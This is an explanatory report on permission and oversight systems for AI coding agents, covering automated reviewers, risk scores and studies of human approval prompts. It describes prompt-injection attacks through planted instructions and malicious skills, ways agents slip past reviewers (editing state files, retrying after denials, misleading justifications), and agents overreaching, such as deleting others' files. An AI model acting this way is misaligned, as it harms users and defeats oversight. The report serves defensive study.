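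Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on simulated tasks such as banking, shopping and managing code, using 7,545 attacks through planted instructions. Without protection, 26.49% of attacks on an agent using Qwen3-235B succeeded. With MetaPermit, none did. On a second model, MiniMax-M2.7, the rate fell from 2.85% to 0.08%, and the remaining cases were scoring errors in which the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning and the agent never acted on it. On Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, 1.50% of attacks still succeeded with MetaPermit.

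The agents also completed fewer of their real tasks during the attacks when MetaPermit was in use. Completion fell from 62.37% to 50.13% for Qwen3-235B and from 62.77% to 53.92% for MiniMax-M2.7. Most of the loss was on open-ended work. On tasks involving GitHub, Qwen3-235B completed 69.11% without MetaPermit and 19.22% with it. Some of these tasks contain useful instructions from third parties, and a rule that ties every argument to the user's original request may block those too.

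Fixed rules make decisions more consistent, but not fully consistent. Ma and colleagues ran 50 queries 20 times each. MetaPermit gave the same decision every time for 42% of them, compared with 32% when the same model decided directly. All five answers stayed the same for only 6% of the queries, so the rules removed some of the variation.

In a harder test, Ma and colleagues gave the model 95 malicious calls along with text containing the rules and a demand for favourable answers. The text lowered the model's risk rating for 16.8% of the calls. None got through, because the model still flagged their arguments as not matching the user's request. A scheme that relied on the risk rating alone would have been easier to fool.

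### Keeping score over a session

Some tools are dangerous only in combination with others in the same session, so a risk label on any one of them can't show the danger. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless if the agent has no way to send anything out. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers point to what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. An attacker can then plant an instruction in a calendar invitation, for example, and get the agent to send out the user's data.

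ClawSentry, a security monitor for coding agents, includes the session's history in its score for each action. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSentry*, use six dimensions:

- *D1*, the danger of the tool
- *D2*, the sensitivity of the target, such as a password file
- *D3*, the danger of the command itself, such as a deletion that includes every subfolder
- *D4*, recent risky or unusually frequent activity in the session
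- *D5*, how little the operator trusts the agent or its workspace
- *D6*, signs that someone has planted instructions

In the high-security setting they tested, the software combines them as follows:

base = 0.40 × the largest of D1, D2 and D3 + 0.25 × D4 + 0.15 × D5

score = base × (1 + 0.70 × D6 / 3)

A score of 0.50 is medium risk, 1.20 is high and 1.80 is critical. The score uses only the largest of the first three factors, because a dangerous command often comes from a dangerous tool and has a sensitive target, and adding all three would count the same danger three times.

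A command that scores 2 on the largest of those three and 0 on everything else has a total of 0.80, which is medium risk. If the agent has just called one tool ten times within five seconds, *D4* rises to 2 and the same command's total rises to 1.30, which is high. If there are also strong signs of planted instructions, *D6* rises to 3 and the total to 2.21, which is critical.

The score mainly determines how closely ClawSentry examines an action. Fixed rules settle the clear cases and mark some actions as critical regardless of their score. A model reviews the uncertain cases, and a second reviewer that can read files but not change them investigates the hardest. Out of 8,310 actions in one set of runs, 1,036 reached the first reviewer and 114 reached the second. ClawSentry also keeps a record of what it has refused during a session, so an agent blocked from deleting a file with one tool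 can't simply try another.

Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry on malicious skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can install. With ClawSentry, the attack success rate across five agents was between 9.09% and 15.03%, compared with published rates of 33.5% to 49.7% for the same agents without protection. In a direct comparison on 60 cases, attacks succeeded 58.33% of the time with no defence, 57.14% with rules that checked each call separately, and 8.62% with ClawSentry.

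With harmless skills, agents completed all of their tasks without ClawSentry and 98.7% with it. With malicious skills, their completion rate for legitimate tasks under ClawSentry was 5.0 to 14.7 percentage points lower than in the published results. In a separate sample of 60 cases, a malicious skill by itself reduced completion from 50.0% to 31.7%, and adding ClawSentry reduced it to 25.0%.

It's hard to tell how much of the protection comes from the session score, because Wang and colleagues report no test without it. Other parts of ClawSentry also contribute. In one test, removing its review of each skill before the agent first uses it raised attack success from 12.73% to 23.73%. Removing its memory of refused actions raised attack success to 19.30%, a difference of about four cases. None of the attackers knew how ClawSentry worked, so an attack designed around its rules might succeed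 more often.

### A shared risk allowance

A session score can miss risk that builds up slowly or across several agents. In the tested setting, ClawSentry stops counting a risky event after five minutes, and each session has its own count. An agent that takes one risky action every ten minutes therefore never gets a high *D4* from those actions.

In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Molly Wang (2026) proposes a fixed risk allowance for the whole job, which she calls progressive risk vesting. The operator defines a catastrophe, such as leaking customer data, and sets the allowance as the highest acceptable chance that one will happen during the job. Before an agent takes an action that could cause a catastrophe, a separate program called the governor must receive a certificate giving an upper limit on the chance that the action will cause one. The governor deducts that amount from the allowance,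 or refuses the action if too little is left.

Suppose the allowance is 1% and each action has a certificate for 0.2%. The agents can take five such actions between them, however many agents there are. The main agent might keep 0.4% for two actions of its own and give 0.6% to a helper. The helper could use 0.4% for two actions and pass the last 0.2% to a helper of its own. A sixth action has to be refused, even if a new agent requests it and it is no riskier than the others.

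The proof is short. Let δ be the allowance, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on the amounts deducted, and *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on the events in which each action causes a catastrophe. Then:

P(any catastrophe) ≤ P(H₁) + P(H₂) + … ≤ the expected value of (a₁ + a₂ + …) ≤ δ

The first step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The second step relies on the certificates, and the third relies on the governor keeping the deductions within the allowance. The actions don't have to be independent, so the limit holds even if one faulty tool could make several of them fail together.

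A limit on each action gives no such guarantee. If the only rule is that no action may carry more than a 0.2% risk of catastrophe, 100 agents could each take five actions at that limit, and all 500 would be allowed. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Making each action safer may not be enough if agents keep handing their authority to new agents. Wang models a system in which every agent with authority has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each passes its authority to 0.6 new agents on average, the total risk is 1.23%. With 1.4 new agents each, the total risk is 51.86%, and cutting the risk per agent to 0.001% only reduces it to 51.10%. The model is extreme because it lets the group grow forever and treats failures as independent. A shared allowance would stop the growth, since each new agent would have less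 left to use.

Under this scheme, creating agents uses none of the allowance as long as they stay in a sandbox where they can't cause the catastrophe. A coding agent could have 14 helpers draft fixes and use its allowance only to deploy the best one. In a simulation with an allowance of 5% and a deduction of 1%, deducting for every helper limited the agent to five drafts. Deducting only for the chosen draft made 14 the best number and improved the average result by 5.75%. The simulation used random numbers to represent drafts of varying quality, so it doesn't show how well real agents would do.

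The guarantee holds only if each certificate is correct given everything known before the action, including why the agent chose it. Suppose half of all proposed deployments carry no risk and the other half carry a 0.4% risk. A certificate for 0.2% is correct on average. But if the main agent handles easy fixes itself and requests deployment only for difficult ones, and those are the risky half, every deployment that goes ahead carries a 0.4% risk. Five of them could then add up to a 2% risk, twice the allowance.

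Wang's proof depends on valid certificates but doesn't include a way to produce them. A model's risk score isn't enough, and human approval doesn't replace a certificate, so an approved action still uses up part of the allowance. The operator's definition of a catastrophe also has to cover the harms that matter, and the sandbox has to prevent them. The limit applies to each job separately, so a company that ran 1,000 jobs a year with an allowance of 1% each could expect a catastrophe in up to ten of them and still be within its limits.

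### Who sets the levels

A tool's supplier knows what its code does, but not which other tools the agent has or whose data it will handle. The agent's maker knows about common attacks across many users, so it can write a sensible default policy, but it doesn't know how each company's systems work. For example, its policy might treat a server called "staging" as a test server when one company keeps real customer records there.

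In Codex, an administrator can correct this by replacing the part of the reviewer's policy that describes the company's environment, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Users can write their own policy, but the company's takes precedence. A user can also ask for one retry of an action that the reviewer has denied, though the reviewer can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. The administrator knows which systems matter most but can't predict everything each developer will need to do.

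A developer may not realise how much a permission rule allows. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`. Such a command can run almost any program, so the rule covers far more than the scripts its author probably had in mind. Users may also avoid deciding in advance. In Yan's user study, most usually chose to be asked each time.

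A model that judges each call sees the request and the exact command. As Trębacz and colleagues describe, Codex's reviewer can approve a nominally risky action because the user explicitly asked for it, which a fixed label can't do. But the model has to work from the conversation, the policy and whatever files it can read, and an attacker may have written some of that text. It also can't account for facts that nobody has recorded. If customers have quietly started using a server named "test", the model will probably rate a deployment there as low risk.

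## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Many permission schemes ask a person to approve risky actions. When Anthropic tested this with 1,053 people, they stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. People did much better in smaller studies, where bad requests were more common and the prompts often used everyday language. People also seem to become less attentive as they see more prompts, and many prompts don't contain the information a reviewer needs.

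### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

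The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), a false-negative rate of 86.4%. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers rejected only 6 that it allowed. Both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
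| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the reviewer stopped alone. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, which was six commands. The commands that the reviewer missed may have been harder for people to catch too, although six cases are too few to be sure.

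Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rejection rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people and don't track the same person as they tire. Testers who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could account for some of the drop.

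The rate in everyday use could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no files to lose. A developer whose mistake could take down a company's website might read more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and a developer at work often has a deadline. Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate for the testers, so the comparison doesn't show how often they rejected safe actions.

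Data from real use suggest the same. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, looking for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. However, users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

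Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is reasonable if people who expect a dangerous change read far more carefully than the average tester, but the experiment didn't measure whether they do.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same article. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

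The approval rate alone can't show whether people catch dangerous actions, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Suppose again that 20 of a coding agent's 1,000 tool calls are dangerous. A developer who rejects all 20, along with 10 harmless calls, has an approval rate of 97%. A developer who rejects 30 calls at random has the same rate but stops fewer than one dangerous call on average. The rise from 93% to 97% could likewise mean that users became less attentive or that the agent made fewer bad requests.

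Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before it starts work. This suggests that they give plans more thought than commands, but it doesn't show how often they catch dangerous plans, because someone may reject a plan when they just prefer a different design.

### Requests in plain language

Human approval worked better in an experiment Yan ran in August 2026 with 113 US residents who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of emails, an airport trip and follow-up tasks. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 necessary and 7 overreaching. Each prompt described the action in ordinary language, including any data, recipient or amount involved.

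One group of 34 people decided on every action. For a second group of 44, a model screened the actions first, allowing 8 automatically and sending the other 10 to the participant. The remaining 35 people first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when they saw a prompt about it. With standing rules, only people whose rule was "ask" saw the prompt.

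| Overreach action | Person decides everything | Model filters first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
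| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

Participants who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for those with a model filter and 39.6% for those with standing rules. After statistical adjustment, participants with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who decided on every action and 14.5 points less than those with the model filter. Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. The model filter blocked nothing and sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, so its result is weak evidence about automated reviewers that can block actions themselves.

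Most of the standing rules left the decision until an action came up. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under the "ask" rules, they were asked about 199 overreach actions and approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. Before the task began, participants had also identified actions the assistant should never take. These came up 56 times, and participants approved them 24 times.

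Yan can't tell why people with standing rules approved more overreach. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, but participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs. Recruitment doesn't seem to explain the gap. Yan assigned all the late recruits to the standing-rules group, but there was also a gap of 25.0 points among the 94 people from the original random assignment.

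Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while Anthropic's professional testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. One likely reason is that Yan's participants saw overreach every few prompts (7 of the 18 actions), while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants also had nothing to do but supervise, and the study took about 11 minutes. Session length can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early on.

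Participants in the two studies also had to make different judgments. Most people can decide whether they want a $25 lounge pass, but recognising a dangerous command takes technical knowledge and close reading. Neither study varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear which matters most.

Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, either. The user may welcome the extra help, and approving it gives the missing permission. This probably explains why 88.2% of the people who decided on every action allowed the airport call, though as a group they blocked 67.6% of the other six overreach actions.

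### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers were most careful about letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, yet 21% often approved even this without close review, and 36% often did so for access to the internet and outside tools.

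Code may be easier to check than a proposed command because a developer can compare the new version of a file with the old one, line by line, and come back to it later. To answer an approval prompt, the developer has to predict what a command will do before it runs. Developers who compared code line by line were also less likely to approve some of the riskier actions without close review, including destructive commands and changes to live systems.

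Among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely, and didn't report using more safeguards. These are associations from a single survey, and skipping a close review can be sensible when an action is familiar and low-risk.

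Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many said they pay more attention when the risk seems higher. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

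These answers could be consistent with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. People may overestimate how careful they are, and someone can read a whole command without realising it is dangerous.

### Fatigue and uninformative prompts

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from repeatedly answering the same kind of prompt. Wang and colleagues note that a request to reorganise an app's login code can set off dozens of prompts. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeats the point of working faster. In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

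Tiredness may not be the only cause. After 50 harmless prompts, even a well-rested person has good reason to expect that the next will be harmless too. Breaks might help someone who is tired, but that expectation would change only if a larger share of the prompts concerned actions worth stopping.

Fatigue also makes past approvals a poor guide to what users want. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, since users may be approving out of habit or to meet a deadline.

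Even an attentive reviewer may not have enough information. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They counted weak user review as a cause in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. Some reports fell into both groups. People are more likely to report failures than successes, so these numbers don't show how often poor prompts lead to harm.

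Like `npm test`, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what it will run. Longer commands can be just as unclear. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, and the approval prompt displayed a script that changed only that word but also included code to check for errors and search the file afterwards.

### Fewer prompts, plans and visible effects

Yan's experiment is a small test of whether fewer prompts help. The model filter cut prompts from 18 to 10, raising the share involving overreach from 39% to 70%. Participants who saw the 10 prompts blocked no more of the overreach than those who saw all 18. The session may have been too short to cause much fatigue, so fewer prompts could make more difference over a full working day.

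An agent can also ask the user to approve a plan before it starts. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent has done any damage, which helps with the most common reason developers intervened in the survey by Wu and colleagues. In that survey, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky command. Salerno and colleagues cite a study of 48 people who preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of waiting until the end.

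However, a plan leaves out details that may be dangerous. A developer who approves "install the missing package, fix the bug and rerun the test" doesn't know which package the agent will choose or what its installer will do. The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that people engage with them, but not that they would notice this kind of danger.

There is better evidence for showing people what an action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead it to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

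Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. They divided the volunteers equally among four versions of the approval prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
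| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the effect seemed to help further, but that difference could be chance, since the adjusted estimate ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer malicious approvals to 3.8 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 malicious requests under each of the two fullest prompts. Half of all the requests were malicious, so people had more reason to be suspicious than most developers do.

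The fuller prompts take longer to read. At the median times, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with short descriptions and 55 minutes with the version organised around effects. Detailed prompts are therefore more practical when the agent asks only occasionally.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system that interrupts people less often by letting them review file changes after the agent has made them. It keeps the changes separate from the user's real files until the user has reviewed and accepted them. It still asks before certain actions it can't undo, such as reading a private login key. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, not counting the final review. It completed about 99% of the tasks either way.

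Zhong and colleagues also set 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes, but the user could still have rejected them at the end. A program played the user, so the tests don't show whether a real person would have rejected the changes.

### Human oversight in EU law

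Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

These rules don't apply yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). An ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants might.

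According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch. Even if a company provides a working "deny" button, regulators might therefore still have to decide whether a prompt that almost everyone approves provides effective oversight.

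*Article 14* requires at least two qualified reviewers to separately confirm some identifications of people. A second reviewer adds only modest protection if each one catches few dangerous commands. Two reviewers who each caught 13.6% would together catch about 25% if their mistakes were independent, and fewer if they tended to overlook the same commands.

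## Can an automated reviewer replace the human approver?

An automated reviewer can take over most routine approvals, and in Anthropic's tests it stopped far more dangerous commands than people answering approval prompts. It is much less reliable when a request doesn't make clear what the agent may change. Anthropic and OpenAI both use such reviewers in their coding agents, and Anthropic has described the design and error rates of its version, Claude Code's auto mode, in detail.

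### Three tiers in auto mode

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, as Anthropic explained in March 2026. Only the third involves the automated reviewer.

| Tier | What it covers | Who decides | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe tools and user rules | Reading and searching files, and anything the user's standing rules allow | Fixed rules | Reading the test |
| 2. Edits inside the project | Writing and changing files in the project folder | Fixed rules | Fixing the faulty file |
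| 3. Everything else | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, helper agents, files outside the project | The automated reviewer | Running the test, installing the package, pushing, deploying |

When auto mode starts, Claude Code sets aside standing rules that would let the agent run almost any code, such as a rule allowing every `python` command. Otherwise, the riskiest commands would skip the reviewer. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, still apply. According to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026, and many of those rules would let the agent run almost any code.

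Edits inside the project skip the reviewer because checking each one would slow down ordinary coding. The developer can also inspect and undo them with version control.

### A quick check and a slower one

The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a one-word answer without reasoning. It is told to block the action if in doubt. The action runs unless the model blocks it, in which case the model looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage is rarely needed.

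The reviewer's instructions include a policy that users can edit. It lists the places to trust, the kinds of action to block and the exceptions. One exception covers packages that the project already lists as requirements, so the reviewer would probably allow the missing package in the running example if it were on that list.

The rest of the instructions are the same for everyone. They tell the reviewer to judge an action by what it does, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a harmful script and then runs it, the reviewer is supposed to evaluate the script. This could help with commands like `npm test`, which run files the agent has just edited. The instructions also treat anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it.

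### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because an agent about to delete a branch might write that the user had implicitly approved it, and the reviewer might believe this. It also removes the results of tool calls, since a web page or file could contain planted instructions. Anthropic argues that the reviewer rarely needs these results, because an action such as sending passwords to an unknown website is wrong whether or not a web page told the agent to do it.

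Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. It caught less overreach when it could read the agent's explanations and the tool results. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Hiding the results can make an action harder for the reviewer to judge. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few selected facts, such as whether a project has unsaved changes before a command that could discard them, and whether the destination of a push is public.

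A separate check scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any. A helper agent gets its task from the main agent, so the task would look to the reviewer like a user's request. The reviewer therefore checks the task when the main agent assigns it, and checks the helper's actions when the helper reports back.

### After a denial

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person. If no one is there to ask, it ends the session.

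These limits keep an agent from trying variations indefinitely, but a few attempts may be enough. In one of Anthropic's tests, the false-negative rate was 17%. If each of three versions of a dangerous action independently had that chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 43%. The real chance is probably lower, because a reviewer that blocks one version is likely to block a similar one.

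### Error rates in ordinary work

Anthropic tested the reviewer in March on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 simulated attempts to send data to outsiders. In each of the 52 cases, an employee had denied the action or Anthropic had flagged it afterwards.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
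| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions that the first stage blocked. It can reverse a block but can't add one, so it reduces false positives and increases false negatives.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, 10 of them dangerous. At these rates, the two stages stop about 8 of the dangerous calls and let about 2 through. They also block about 40 harmless calls, so only about one block in six is correct. The first stage alone would stop about 9 dangerous calls but block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks but lets through one more dangerous call. Since the agent can usually recover from a needless block by retrying once, adding the second stage may be a mistake if the extra dangerous call could wipe a live database.

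The 17% is a rough estimate because it represents only about nine misses. The true rate for similar cases could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 17% also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a model to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the reviewer would treat this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

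A high number of denials doesn't show that the reviewer is catching real danger. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the reviewer is doing useful work. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one denial.

### Codex's Auto-review

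OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. It decides on requests that would otherwise go to a person, mostly for actions that need access outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied 7. The agent found a safer approach after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

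Codex's reviewer gets more information than auto mode's. According to OpenAI, it can read the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, and can run read-only lookups. It doesn't get the agent's hidden reasoning. The extra information can help it identify what a command will affect, but an attacker or the agent may have written some of it.

Codex also stops sooner after repeated denials. While the agent is working on a single user message, Codex interrupts it after three denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

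OpenAI tested the reviewer mainly on synthetic cases, because dangerous actions were rare in its own traffic. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overreach and 99.3% of planted instructions to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for planted instructions fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, although Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the additional misses weren't serious enough to deny. On the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench, the reviewer would have rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the runs.

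The resulting false-negative rate for overreach, 9.7%, can't be compared directly with auto mode's 17%, because OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used cases from real sessions. For harmless actions, OpenAI measured how many of the requests approved by users the reviewer also approved, which was 99.1%. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct denials, since people often approve dangerous actions.

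Auto-review doesn't check actions that the sandbox permits, so it can't catch any harm they cause. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could stay inside the sandbox or write a request that looks harmless. OpenAI's testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands.

### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Independent researchers have found much higher false-negative rates on ambiguous requests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode with AmPermBench, which contains 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, clean up generated files or delete old branches. Each request has a clear purpose but leaves out details such as which items the agent may change. Agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the ones that went too far according to the benchmark's answer key.

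Part of the problem was that the reviewer never saw 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) because they were edits inside the project. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state, which could achieve the same result. In the file clean-up tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of the prohibited actions. Based on the published percentages, unseen edits made up a little under half of all misses.

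The reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions it saw, allowing 70.3% of the prohibited ones and blocking 31.9% of the permitted ones. Sending every edit to the same reviewer would therefore probably reduce misses only modestly. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) also tested a version published in October, in which edits that Claude Code already allows inside the working folder still skipped the reviewer.

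The false-negative rates of 17% and 81% measure different things. The 17% estimates how often the reviewer misses overreach in everyday work. It is based on 52 cases from Anthropic, in many of which a person had recognised at the time that the action went too far. The 81% comes from AmPermBench, which contains only ambiguous requests, and measures how often auto mode allows changes outside limits that the user may never have mentioned. Neither rate measures how often an agent will cause harm, which also depends on how often it attempts something dangerous.

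*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, supports this explanation. The researchers reran the AmPermBench tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, another coding agent. Codex now used a newer reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the researchers also had that model review changes inside the sandbox. The reviewers missed 54% of the overreach in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. But 132 of the 143 overreaching actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any tool result. In one case, the user asked the agent to remove old files from a range of tickets (work requests), and the agent tried to delete a colleague's files. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit.

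Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Overreach missed, original request | Overreach missed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

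The figures for the original requests differ slightly from the first run because the models' answers vary. Claude Code's reviewer missed 10, 13 or 16 of the same 24 actions in different runs. Each reviewer also judged its own agent's actions, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the three products.

Stronger models didn't solve the problem. In Codex and Qwen Code, they missed slightly more of the overreach. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in every second-stage review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

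Even when the limits are stated, a reviewer may need to see tool results to apply them. A command to cancel a job often contains only the job's number, while the owner's name is in an earlier search result. Yang and colleagues tested reviewers using a common procedure modelled on Qwen Code's, and found that they missed 60% of the wrong cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. Anthropic accepted this disadvantage when it hid tool results from auto mode's reviewer. The test didn't include planted instructions in the tool results, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would be worth the added exposure to attacks.

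Codex's reviewer had a different weakness. It sometimes classed an action as unauthorised by the user but approved it anyway because the likely damage was small. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk, and blocked all 46 it had rated as poorly authorised and high-risk.

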